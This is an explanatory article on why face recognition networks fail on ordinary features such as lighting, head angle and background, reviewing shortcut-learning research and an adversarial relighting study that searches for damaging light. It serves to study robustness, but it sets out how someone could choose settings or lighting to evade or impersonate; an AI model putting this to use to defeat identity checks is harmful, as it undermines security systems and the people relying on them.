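# Ordinary image features that act as attacks on face recognition because of what the network learned

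## When does an ordinary feature of a photograph become adversarial?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to identify the people in them. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to check travellers, and some authorities run it on surveillance cameras. Research began in the 1960s, and by 1966 researchers had identified the main difficulty as "the great variability in head rotation and tilt, lighting intensity and angle" (quoted in Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*).

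Neural networks that learn from millions of photographs have removed much of that difficulty. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The best algorithm failed to match two visa photographs of the same person 0.07% of the time, at a setting where it wrongly matched different people 0.01% of the time. On border-kiosk pictures, where people do not pose for the camera, the best algorithm failed 3.38% of the time, though at a setting ten times stricter.

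Some of the remaining errors are systematic. During training, a network can learn to identify people by a property that does not define them, such as the background or the direction of the light. It can then misidentify the person in an ordinary photograph, and anyone who knows which property the network uses can deliberately arrange such a photograph.

### From photograph to decision

At enrolment, a face recognition system computes a compact template from a reference photograph and stores it. Later, it computes a template from a new photograph and compares the two. Verification makes one such comparison to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Identification repeats the comparison across a gallery of known people, so verification is the case to understand.

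A separate program first detects the face in the picture and estimates five landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The system then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until the landmarks lie as close as possible to fixed positions, and crops the result, typically to 112 × 112 pixels. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes this sequence as the one that deployed systems use.

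The network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used training method in which the list has 512 numbers. During training, the network has to sort photographs by person, and each person in the training set gets a direction in the 512-dimensional space. Training turns each photograph's embedding towards its person's direction, reducing the angle between them from about 90° to about 30°. Engineers then discard the sorting layer and keep the part that produces embeddings, which also works on people outside the training set.

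To compare two embeddings a and b, the system computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so only the angle between the embeddings affects the result. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how a surveillance scene of about two million pixel values shrinks to 12,544 pixels after alignment, then to 512 numbers, then to one score. That score does not show where it came from. Kim and colleagues point out that the embedding merges all visible cues, including scars, expression and age, and that it is hard to work out afterwards which of them produced a match.

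In the last step, the system declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold, which engineers set from data. Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 photographs, treated all 124,750 possible pairs as impostor pairs (pairs that show two different people) and chose the similarity that only 1% of them exceeded. For four common networks, this gave thresholds from 0.179 to 0.467, so a similarity of 0.3 is a match in one network but not in another.

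A face recognition system makes a false accept when it matches an impostor pair (images of two different people) and a false reject when it fails to match a genuine pair (two images of the same person). Raising the match threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests one false accept in 10,000 attempts by strangers and one false reject in 100,000 attempts by the owner as a good balance. Stricter settings are feasible, since in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026), four commercial algorithms falsely rejected at most 1% of genuine pairs even at thresholds that accepted one impostor pair in a million.

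These figures hold only for images like those used to train and calibrate the system. Sony and colleagues tested this on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of 13,233 photographs. At a threshold for 0.01% false accepts, ArcFace accepted 98.86% of genuine pairs on tight 112 × 112 crops but only 32.88% on 250 × 250 images with background. AdaFace, a later network, fell from 99.09% to 77.31%. Such networks normally train on tight crops, so the unfamiliar framing may have contributed as much to the drop as anything in the background.

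### Engineered, accidental and chosen

The literature on attacks mostly concerns engineered perturbations, changes that someone computes to fool a model. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) describes the task as an optimisation problem, which is to find the image x′ closest to an image x that the model labels differently from x. One early method computes, for every pixel, whether a brighter or darker value would increase the model's error, then moves each pixel slightly in that direction in a single step. *Biometrics* (2021) reports that AdvFaces, a generator of adversarial face images, cut ArcFace's true accepts on Labeled Faces in the Wild from 99.82% to 0.17%, at 0.1% false accepts. The changes are so subtle that they are very hard to detect, and no camera would produce them on its own.

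An ordinary feature can cause an error without anyone computing an attack or intending harm. The best-known demonstration comes from object recognition. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs of everyday things and animals, deleted every one that a standard classifier got right, and kept the clear pictures among the rest. A different classifier, not used in the selection, scored about 2% on them, roughly 90 points below its usual accuracy. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. They noticed that backgrounds caused some of the errors, because the classifiers linked snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Models have changed a good deal since 2019, but this kind of error is still relevant here.

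The title *Natural Adversarial Examples* is a little paradoxical, because the usual definition of an adversarial example, which Hendrycks and colleagues quote from Ian Goodfellow and others, requires that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake. Nobody designed these photographs, but Hendrycks and colleagues selected them because the model misclassified them. An earlier paper, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), used nearly the same term in a different sense, for a misclassified image that an imperceptible change would correct. That definition covers images close to a decision boundary, whatever the reason they are there.

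In the remaining case, a person deliberately uses an ordinary feature because it causes the error. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness as the ability to handle both intentional and unintentional variations in the input. An adversary introduces intentional variations to attack the system. Unintentional ones arise without any wish to fool it, and the paper's examples include accidental covering of the face and plastic surgery to correct a disease. An attacker may try to pass for somebody else (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised (evasion, which Singh and colleagues call obfuscation and others call dodging).

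Singh and colleagues discuss disguises such as sunglasses, hats and scarves, which an impostor may use deliberately but which people also wear for ordinary reasons. If the two resulting photographs are identical pixel for pixel, the network computes the same embedding and makes the same mistake. Knowing the person's intent helps us judge them and estimate how often the mistake will occur, but it doesn't help explain why the network makes it. Singh and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that an adversary can exploit a model's weakness on unfamiliar variations, and that the same weakness can unintentionally produce biased decisions.

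Intent does affect how often harmful values of a feature turn up, because someone who looks for one will find it sooner than chance would supply it. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (2021) measured this with computer-generated faces, using 62 parameters to control their shape, skin texture and pose. Searching over the parameters was more consistent than random sampling at finding faces that the networks failed to verify. The weaknesses it found included unusual poses. When the researchers varied only two parameters, just one of the networks had any failing region, so the danger depended on the particular network as well as the feature. However, most of the 62 parameters alter the face itself, and only the two for pose are ordinary features in the sense meant here.

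### Four conditions

An accident and a deliberate choice have the same structure on the side of the image and the network. Four conditions capture it:

1. The feature occurs in normal photographs.
2. The identity of the people shown stays the same when the feature changes.
3. The system's decision does not stay the same.
4. The network acquired its dependence on the feature in training.

The first condition rules out computed pixel patterns. It also rules out cruder alterations that nobody optimised against the network but that do not occur in everyday photography. For example, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, drew random black lines one pixel wide across photographs from a police database. At a 1% false accept rate, the share of genuine pairs accepted by VGG-Face, a network of that period,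 fell from 78.4% to 50.3%.

The second condition makes the outcome an error, because a pair of photographs that showed one person before the light moved still shows one person afterwards. The third makes the outcome depend on the threshold. A feature may shift every similarity score a little and remain harmless as long as no pair crosses the threshold, but it can become adversarial when an operator picks a stricter or looser setting.

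The fourth condition, that the network uses a shortcut, is the hardest to establish. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar tests but relies on something other than the intended evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a prediction that changes while the content of the image does not as an indication that "something akin to shortcut learning" may be going on. It is only an indication because the feature may instead have hidden the face, which is a common alternative explanation.

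Sunglasses are an ordinary feature that can make a face recognition system reject a genuine match. This failure does not necessarily mean that the network learned anything wrong, because sunglasses cover the eyes, which it was right to use as evidence. In a 2018 study, Goswami and colleagues drew a black band across the eyes in a random half of the images. The share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 78.4% to 10.9% for VGG-Face and from 89.3% to 26.7% for LightCNN. Both networks are long out of date, but the results illustrate how much recognition can suffer when the eyes are hidden.

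Even so, the VGG-Face figure probably reflects more than lost evidence. Half of the images were unaltered, so about a quarter of the pairs had no band in either picture. At the old threshold, those pairs alone would have kept the rate near 20%. The rate fell below that, which suggests that the threshold for 1% false accepts had risen. The most likely reason is that two strangers' embeddings become more similar when both have a black band across the eyes. If so, the band removed evidence from some pairs and added a misleading resemblance to others, and a single accuracy figure combines the two effects. Separating them requires tests that vary one thing at a time.

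### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how one dependence can produce both kinds of error. Suppose that a network's similarity score is the average of identity similarity (how alike the faces are) and context similarity (how alike everything outside the face is, such as background and clothing). The threshold is 0.5. Identity similarity is 0.8 for two photographs of one person and 0.2 for photographs of two different people. Context similarity is 0.9 if both photographs come from the same setting and 0 if the settings are unrelated.

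| Pair | Setting | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Shared | (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 | 0.85 | Match, correct |
| Genuine | Unrelated | (0.8 + 0) / 2 | 0.40 | No match, false reject |
| Impostor | Shared | (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 | 0.55 | Match, false accept |
| Impostor | Unrelated | (0.2 + 0) / 2 | 0.10 | No match, correct |

In the second row, the person is the same and the faces are as similar as those in the first row, but the setting has changed. The false reject is an accident if the person happened to move house between the two photographs, and an evasion if they knew the network depended on the setting and chose the new one for that reason. The same distinction applies to the third row, where the settings may resemble each other by chance or because someone chose one to impersonate another person.

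Any threshold that accepts the genuine pair in unrelated settings also accepts the impostor pair in a shared setting, because the impostor pair scores higher. Reducing the weight on context enough fixes this. If w is the weight on context and 1 − w is the weight on identity, the genuine pair scores 0.8(1 − w) and the impostor pair scores 0.2 + 0.7w. These scores are equal at w = 0.4, and below that value some threshold separates them. With the threshold at 0.5, all four decisions are correct once w is 0.375 or less. The network still depends on context, but the third condition no longer holds for these pairs.

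Such a fault can go unnoticed when the genuine pairs in a test always share a setting and the impostor pairs never do. The test then covers only the first and last rows of the table, and the system passes it without an error.

Real networks have no separate context term that one could read off, and a tight crop removes much of the background, though lighting, pose and beards survive it. The general point still applies. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that the similarity of two face images may depend on properties of both, including image quality and hair colour. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a counterpart to the third row. They examined four thresholds that researchers have copied from paper to paper since 2021, supposedly set for 1% false accepts. The thresholds let through between 0.79% and 2.04% of impostor pairs on aligned crops, and between 2.32% and 5.36% on whole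 photographs. The researchers attribute the increase to the background and framing that whole photographs of different people share. One network, MobileFace, needed a threshold of 0.402 instead of 0.288 to get back to 1%. A repeat with one photograph each of a set of labelled people gave the same pattern, with up to 8.9% false accepts on whole photographs. However, switching from crops to whole photographs also changes the size of the face, so it is unknown how much of the effect is due to the background alone.

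## Why does a face recognition network learn to depend on such features?

Training changes a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network sorts the training photographs by person. The loss is the network's only guide to what a face is. If the network comes to depend on a lamp or a backdrop, either that dependence reduced the loss or the loss did not penalize it.

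### The loss

In the ArcFace method of Deng and colleagues, the loss for one photograph is:

loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

Here θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the direction of the person it shows, and θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the direction of another person j. The sum is over everyone else in the training set. The margin m is 0.5 radians (about 29°), and the scaling factor s is 64. Training minimises the average of this loss over batches of 512 photographs.

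The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability the network gives to the right person. When it is close to 1, the loss is close to 0. The margin makes the task harder than just sorting photographs by person, because the formula treats each photograph as if it were 29° further from its own person's direction than it is.

One training set that Deng and colleagues used has 85,000 people. Suppose a photograph's embedding is at right angles to the directions of all the other people. If it is 60° from its own person's direction, the loss works out to about 9.8. At 45° the loss is about 0.001, and at smaller angles it is practically zero.

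The photograph affects this formula only through the angles, and the label only determines which angle is θ. No term refers to eyes, skin, background or light. Two networks that give the training photographs the same embeddings therefore have the same loss, even if one relies on the shape of the nose and the other on the position of the lamp.

Suppose that this training set has 20 photographs of a person named Nora, 16 of them taken in one portrait studio with a lamp on the left. The shading on her face remains after cropping, and traces that people cannot see may remain too. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines how general image networks rely on such traces, mainly those of JPEG compression.

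If nobody else in the training set sat in that studio, a network that detects only the shading can place 16 photographs close to Nora's direction. If the other four stay 60° away from it, the average loss on her photographs is about 2. The network can then bring the loss close to zero either by learning Nora's face, which would help with all 20 photographs, or by memorising peculiarities of the four.

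The shading helps identify Nora even if other people were photographed in the same studio. If 64 photographs of other people come from it, only 20% of photographs with that shading show Nora, but that is still far higher than the 1 in 290,000 chance that a random photograph from the set shows her.

Nora's direction is discarded with the sorting layer after training, but the remaining layers still turn the shading into part of the embedding. The lamp can then cause both false accepts and false rejects, as context did in the previous section's example. Face datasets contain similar associations. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) reports correlations between facial attributes and identity that recognition benchmarks often overlook.

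### Shortcuts and gaps in coverage

Nora's lamp meets the definition of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about software that predicts how well an algorithm will solve a given problem. The paper splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but only during training. The lamp helps to identify Nora in the training set, but not when the system has to recognize her at an airport.

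A different fault arises if all the training photographs, Nora's and everyone else's, show the face from the front. Head angle then carries no information about identity, so the network cannot learn to use it as a shortcut. But the loss was never computed on a face in profile, so nothing in training determined where the embedding of a profile should go. This gap in coverage fits the fourth condition of the previous section (that the network acquired its dependence in training) only loosely, because training failed to remove a sensitivity to head angle rather than rewarding one.

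A single error rate can include errors from both faults, but they need different fixes. Another thousand pictures from Nora's studio would strengthen the shortcut, whereas a modest number of profile pictures might close the gap.

### Why ordinary tests miss a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes nested groups of rules that a network could learn. Some rules classify the training data correctly. A subset of these also works on new data from the same source, and it includes shortcuts as well as the intended rule. Distinguishing the shortcuts from the intended rule requires data that differ systematically from the training set.

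The paper illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing once the researchers removed the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use location. It could also have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit the training pictures, so nothing in them could have shown the network which one people intended.

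Similarly, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

On this account, a network learns a shortcut only when the data contains one and the training method favors it. Training for classification uses any feature that separates the classes well enough, without requiring a full description of the object. Cross-entropy losses, which include ArcFace, encourage a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A larger dataset seldom removes such shortcuts, because the same habits of photography recur in it.

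*NearID* (2026) compares two versions of a network that embeds the identity of the subject in a picture's foreground, one trained with many of the backgrounds blacked out and the other with all of them intact. On whole pictures, both versions passed about 99% of the tests of telling near-identical subjects apart. On a second benchmark with the backgrounds removed, the version trained on intact backgrounds scored 21% and the other 32%. Because reliance on a shortcut can go unnoticed when the shortcut and the object point to the same answer, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) gives priority to test images in which they point to different answers.

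### When the easier cue outweighs the better one

Nora's lamp identifies her less reliably than her face does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether training favors the more reliable feature. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

They generated artificial data with two classes and two features. The core feature predicted the class correctly 90% of the time. The shortcut was usually less accurate, but they amplified its signal to make it easier for the network to pick up. They compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, which also makes some use of a correlated shortcut. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and with enough amplification they relied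 on it more than on the core feature. Adding layers increased this excess reliance, while linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs, showed little of it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically, using several approximations, for a wide two-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). Under these approximations, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ increases with its predictivity. For example, μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.52 for one that is right 70% of the time. The less predictive feature therefore has more influence once it is about 2.4 times as available.

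A feature's area is one of the things that make it available to an image network. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network tended to rely on the larger shape's colour even when it predicted the class less reliably than the smaller shape's. In composite photographs of birds on land or water, the network depended on the background more than its reliability justified. It recognised birds on the wrong background better when the researchers shrank the background, cut patches out of it or removed its colour.

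The same excess appeared with photographs of celebrities' faces. The network had to predict whether somebody had labelled a face "attractive", and a smile influenced its prediction more than it should have. This task involves judging an attribute, so the result does not show how the network would weigh a smile when recognising a person. But the argument about area plausibly extends to identity, because a lamp changes the shading over the whole cropped image, while the difference between two noses takes up a few pixels.

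Later theory supports the general trade-off. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, in a simplified model, that a network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature, and α reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. A spurious feature that agrees 80% of the time, like a lamp in 16 of 20 photographs, would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as the core feature. Nora's case has thousands of classes, so the figure is only a rough guide. The two quantities may also be hard to separate in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability itself rose with its correlation to the right answer.

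### A controlled experiment on coverage

Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) ran the clearest experiment on gaps in coverage, reported in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*. They generated 30 artificial people from a statistical model of three-dimensional face scans, which let them choose the head angle and lighting for every picture, and they used random textures as backgrounds. They trained two networks of the time, AlexNet and VGG-16, to name the person in a picture, then tested the networks on the same 30 people at evenly spaced angles from −90° (full profile) to 90°.

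| Head angles in training | AlexNet, correct | VGG-16, correct |
|---|---|---|
| All angles equally often | 99.98% | 99.44% |
| All angles, mostly near frontal | 99.23% | 98.97% |
| −45° to 45° only | 77.6% | 85.9% |
| −90° to 0° only | 81.8% | 86.9% |
| −45°, 0° and 45° only | 69.3% | 81.9% |
| −45° and 45° only | 51.8% | 70.5% |

When AlexNet and VGG-16 were trained on angles from −45° to 45°, both did well inside that range and much worse outside it. If they made almost no errors inside the range, then based on the totals, AlexNet recognised roughly 55% of the faces outside it and VGG-16 roughly 70%.

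The bias towards frontal faces is closer to that of real photo collections, and the overall recognition rate can hide its effect. Kortylewski and colleagues kept the number of training images constant and drew the face angles from a bell curve centred on 0°. AlexNet's overall error rate rose only from 0.02% to 0.77%, but the errors were mainly at the extreme angles. If all the errors had fallen on the two outermost of the 33 test angles, recognition there would have dropped by about 13 percentage points.

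The paper gives the bell curve a standard deviation of 7, without a unit. Degrees seem unlikely, because almost no training face would then have turned beyond 30°, and the network should have done about as badly as the one restricted to 45°. If the unit is the sampling step of 5.6°, the standard deviation is about 39°, and the training set included a few profiles. The small drop in the overall rate would then mean that even a few examples of an angle help a great deal.

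Kortylewski and colleagues next tested whether a network can learn about profiles from other people's pictures. Half of the people appeared in training only at angles from −90° to 0°, and the other half only from 0° to 90°. Together they covered every angle, but the networks did only slightly better at angles where they had not seen a given person than when training had included nobody at those angles. The researchers conclude that the networks could not separate the effect of head angle from the effect of identity.

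This design also allows a shortcut, which the researchers do not discuss. In training, a head turned to one side always belonged to one of the same 15 people, so the direction alone ruled out half of the candidates. A network that relied on direction would misidentify people who turned the other way in the test. The experiment cannot show how much of the failure came from this shortcut rather than from the missing views.

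They then tried to repair the fault with regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, hoping that a network with less freedom would memorise less. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights and L2 their squares. They raised both penalties to the highest level at which training still worked, which helped AlexNet slightly and VGG-16 not at all. They tested this only on the split between the two groups of people, so the result does not directly cover the bias towards frontal faces. A penalty on weights seems unlikely to reduce that bias, because it adds no information about how a person looks from the side.

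Leaving some light directions out of the training images reduced accuracy much less. When the training light came only from −90° to 0° and the heads faced forward, AlexNet recognised 95.6% of the faces under all light directions and VGG-16 recognised 93.7%. However, the artificial light cast no hard shadows. The researchers suspect that the networks relied on edges in the image, which soft light barely changes.

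Kortylewski and colleagues repeated two of the tests, on sparse head angles and on missing light directions, with photographs of 30 real people from a laboratory database, and found similar patterns. They regard this as a proof of concept and say the results need confirmation on datasets with millions of identities. The main limitation now is that both networks are long out of date. The task also differed from verification, because the networks only had to name people they had trained on.

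### Architecture and training time

VGG-16 handled the same gaps better than AlexNet, so a network's design matters. More recently, researchers have examined whether design also affects shortcuts, but they used general image classifiers or attribute tasks, so their work is only indirectly relevant to face recognition.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to small training images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, placing it in a position that indicated the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the square and much worse without it. Accuracy fell most for vision transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part, and least for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

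The experiment's design may have favoured convolutional networks, because their filters make it harder to use location, and the squares differed only in location. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) found no such ranking when it compared networks of similar size and tuned them equally. The best transformer and the best convolutional network both scored about 52% on the group of images they handled worst. Newer architectures did better than older ones in both families. It is too early to call a face recognition system safer because it uses one family or the other.

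It is also unclear whether longer training makes a network depend less on such features. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network that had to sort coloured digits learned the colour first, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Suhail and Sethi's networks instead depended more on the white square the longer they trained, probably because the square indicated the right answer in every training image, so the networks were never penalised for using it.

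Truong and Truong (2026) support this explanation with an experiment in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They put a coloured border around small photographs of ten kinds of objects, varied how often the colour matched the class, and then tested the network without borders. It got 78.2% right when the colour had matched half of the time, 74.8% at a match of 80%, and 58.5% at 95%. When the colour had always matched, it got 10.2%, about the same as guessing. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network on a simple logical task, the spurious feature always comes to dominate if the correlation is as strong as possible. By this measure, Nora's four photographs from outside the studio help more than one would expect from so few.

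Truong and Truong also propose a theory of when a network abandons a shortcut. They assume that a rule based on a shortcut needs larger weights than one based on the real structure of the data. Weight decay, a form of the L2 penalty, shrinks all weights a little at every step and so gradually moves the network from the first rule to the second. If V₁ and V₂ are the squared sizes of the weights under the two rules, η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay, the delay T grows in proportion to

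log(V₁ / V₂) / (ηλ)

Weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, and excessive decay should prevent learning altogether.

The evidence for this theory is weak. On the bordered photographs, the delay did not shrink in proportion as λ grew, as the researchers acknowledge. Accuracy without borders was highest under weak decay (58% to 69%), where the shortcut should persist according to the theory, and only 55% to 58% under medium decay. The argument is also inconsistent, because the shortcut has the larger weights by definition but the smaller ones in one explanation of why networks learn it first.

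Truong and Truong's test on celebrity faces also gives the theory little support. The network had to detect smiles, with blond hair as the misleading cue. As weight decay increased, accuracy on the group the network handled worst fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.0%. On composite bird photographs, worst-group accuracy stayed below 10% at every setting. Truong and Truong attribute both results to shortcuts that the network cannot separate cleanly from the real features, which may well be normal with faces. Kortylewski and colleagues had already found that a strong L2 penalty did little to improve recognition across head angles.

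### Is this poor learning?

A network that recognises Nora by her lamp has learned well in the usual technical sense, because it minimised the loss it was given. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows this with an experiment in which one feature always gave the right answer and a shortcut gave it only in part of the data. The trained network used the shortcut wherever it worked and memorised the remaining training examples. Its final loss was around one billionth, so the optimisation had not got stuck.

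The paper traces the result to a bias in the training method. Many rules can sort the training data without error, but gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the one with the widest margin between the classes, and using a strong shortcut signal is an easy way to widen that margin. The proof concerns a simple linear task, but the outcome matches the one that seemed possible for Nora, in which the network relies on a lamp for 16 photographs and on memory for four.

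*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* calls such errors "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". That description is better than "poor learning", but it slightly understates how much the training method is at fault. The networks that Hermann and colleagues trained relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier for the same data did, so the training method did not make the best use of those data.

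When the training images leave out some poses, the problem lies more in the data than in the method, since no method can determine exactly how a particular person looks in profile without an image of that profile. But a good method can still produce a better estimate. When Kortylewski and colleagues trained two networks on the same images, all of heads turned 45° to either side, VGG-16 recognised frontal faces more than twice as often as AlexNet.

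## Can lighting or pose alone make recognition fail?

Two everyday photographs of a person usually differ in lighting, head angle, expression and age, so researchers can't tell from a failed match alone which difference caused it. To isolate one feature, they need a controlled pair, meaning two versions of an image that differ only in that feature. Most researchers make the second version with software.

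Such experiments show that turning the head can make recognition fail for some people, and that carefully chosen lighting can sharply reduce accuracy. Randomly chosen lighting reduces it much less unless the change is large. The evidence from real photographs is considerably better for pose than for lighting.

### How to change only the light

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, treated the skin as a matte surface. Each pixel of a photograph I is then the product of the reflectance R (how much light that patch of skin sends back) and the shading (how much light reaches it):

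I = R · f(N, L)

Here N is the direction in which each patch of the face points, and L describes the light with nine numbers. One of them sets the overall brightness, three make the light stronger from one side, from above or from the front, and five add finer variation. Software estimates N and L from the photograph. To replace the light L with a new light L′, the method multiplies each pixel by the ratio of the new shading to the old:

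I′ = I · f(N, L′) / f(N, L)

If the new light halves the shading on one cheek, the pixels there become half as bright. The reflectance cancels out, so moles, eyebrows and skin colour do not change. The method therefore preserves identity by design, as long as the estimate of N is good. Zhang and colleagues did not ask people whether they still recognised the faces.

They then searched for the light that minimises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of I′ and I, changing each of the nine numbers by at most ε. At each of ten steps, the search computes whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the similarity, and moves the number by a tenth of ε in that direction. This is a worst-case search, one that uses a model's outputs or gradients to find the most damaging value of a feature. For comparison, they drew the nine changes at random within the same bound.

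### Random light and searched light

The main test used FaceNet, a network from 2015, and CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Zhang and colleagues took 16 photographs of each person, relit eight of them, and compared these with the other eight and with photographs of other people. They had searched only for lighting that made each picture unlike its own original, so the test measured whether the relighting also disrupted matches with other photographs of the same person.

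They report the result as the AUC, the area under the curve of true accepts against false accepts. It equals the probability that a random genuine pair scores higher than a random impostor pair, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. It does not depend on a threshold.

| Light on the test photographs | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9965 | 0.9459 | 0.9613 |
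| Random, ε = 0.2 | 0.9953 | 0.9399 | 0.9560 |
| Searched, ε = 0.2 | 0.9841 | 0.9168 | 0.9317 |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.9258 | 0.9424 |
| Searched, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 | 0.8486 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.8769 | 0.8842 |
| Searched, ε = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 | 0.7328 |

With unaltered photographs, FaceNet ranked an impostor pair above a genuine one in 0.35% of comparisons. At ε = 0.4, this rose to 0.72% under random light and 10.5% under light found by search. At ε = 0.8, the rates were 4.9% and 27.6%, respectively. Someone who tests a network only under random light could therefore conclude that it is robust, even though other light within the same bound causes far more errors.

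Stronger lighting changes also degrade the image. Zhang and colleagues measured this with BRISQUE, an automatic quality score that is higher for less natural pictures. On CelebA, searched light raised BRISQUE from 33.5 to 39.9 at ε = 0.4 and to 44.7 at ε = 0.8, while random light raised it to 34.2 and 38.1. Some of the errors at ε = 0.8 may therefore occur because the picture no longer looks like an ordinary photograph, which would violate the first of the four conditions for an adversarial feature.

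The effect at ε = 0.2 is smaller, but both quality scores stayed close to those of the originals. Light found by search produced 1.6% wrong rankings, compared with 0.5% for random light. This is the experiment's best evidence that ordinary-looking light can do more harm when somebody chooses it.

The paper also weakens the comparison by describing the random baseline in two ways. In one passage, Zhang and colleagues applied random light with the formula above, and in another they used a separate neural network for relighting portraits. If they used the network, the gap between random and searched light partly reflects the difference between two rendering methods.

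In a variant of the attack, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict damaging light in a single step and rendered the result with the same type of portrait network. This variant reduced FaceNet's AUC on CelebA to 0.963, while random light at ε = 0.4 left it at 0.993. The two had about the same NIQE score, although the variant's BRISQUE score was somewhat worse. So the choice of light probably matters even when the renderer is similar, but exactly how much is uncertain.

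### Does the damage carry over to other networks?

Zhang and colleagues used only FaceNet to search for lighting that makes recognition fail, then tested the same images on ArcFace and CosFace. At ε = 0.4, the AUC fell by 0.101 for FaceNet, 0.107 for ArcFace and 0.113 for CosFace. The drop was therefore at least as large for the two networks not used in the search.

This makes it unlikely that the search found only a weakness peculiar to FaceNet. All three networks may have learned from similar photographs and so have similar gaps in what they learned. Or the light may have hidden part of the face, for instance by leaving one side nearly black, which would make the face harder for any network to recognize. Testing human viewers would help decide between these explanations, since people should also struggle if the light hid too much of the face.

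At ε = 0.4 and 0.8, FaceNet was most sensitive to light from below. People rarely photograph faces lit this way, so training sets probably contain few such pictures. The sensitivity therefore fits a gap in the training data better than a learned shortcut. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because light from below also makes faces look strange to people.

Two of the results should be treated with caution. ArcFace is newer than FaceNet and usually better, but here it had a lower AUC even on unaltered photographs. The same face detector cropped the photographs for all three networks, and ArcFace may have needed a different crop, since its accuracy drops steeply with unfamiliar framing. On VGGFace2, a second set of photographs, the paper reports an AUC of 0.9455 for ArcFace under random light at ε = 0.4, well above the 0.8664 for unaltered photographs. The values for the neighbouring bounds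 are 0.8604 and 0.7890, so 0.9455 is most likely a misprint, perhaps for 0.8455.

FaceNet showed the same pattern on VGGFace2 as on CelebA. Its AUC was 0.974 on unaltered pictures, 0.963 with random lighting at ε = 0.4 and 0.834 with lighting chosen by a search.

The experiment tested only evasion, because the search made each picture less similar to its original and never more similar to a chosen stranger. The lower AUC could also reflect higher scores for impostor pairs, which would mean more false accepts, but the paper does not report results for genuine and impostor pairs separately.

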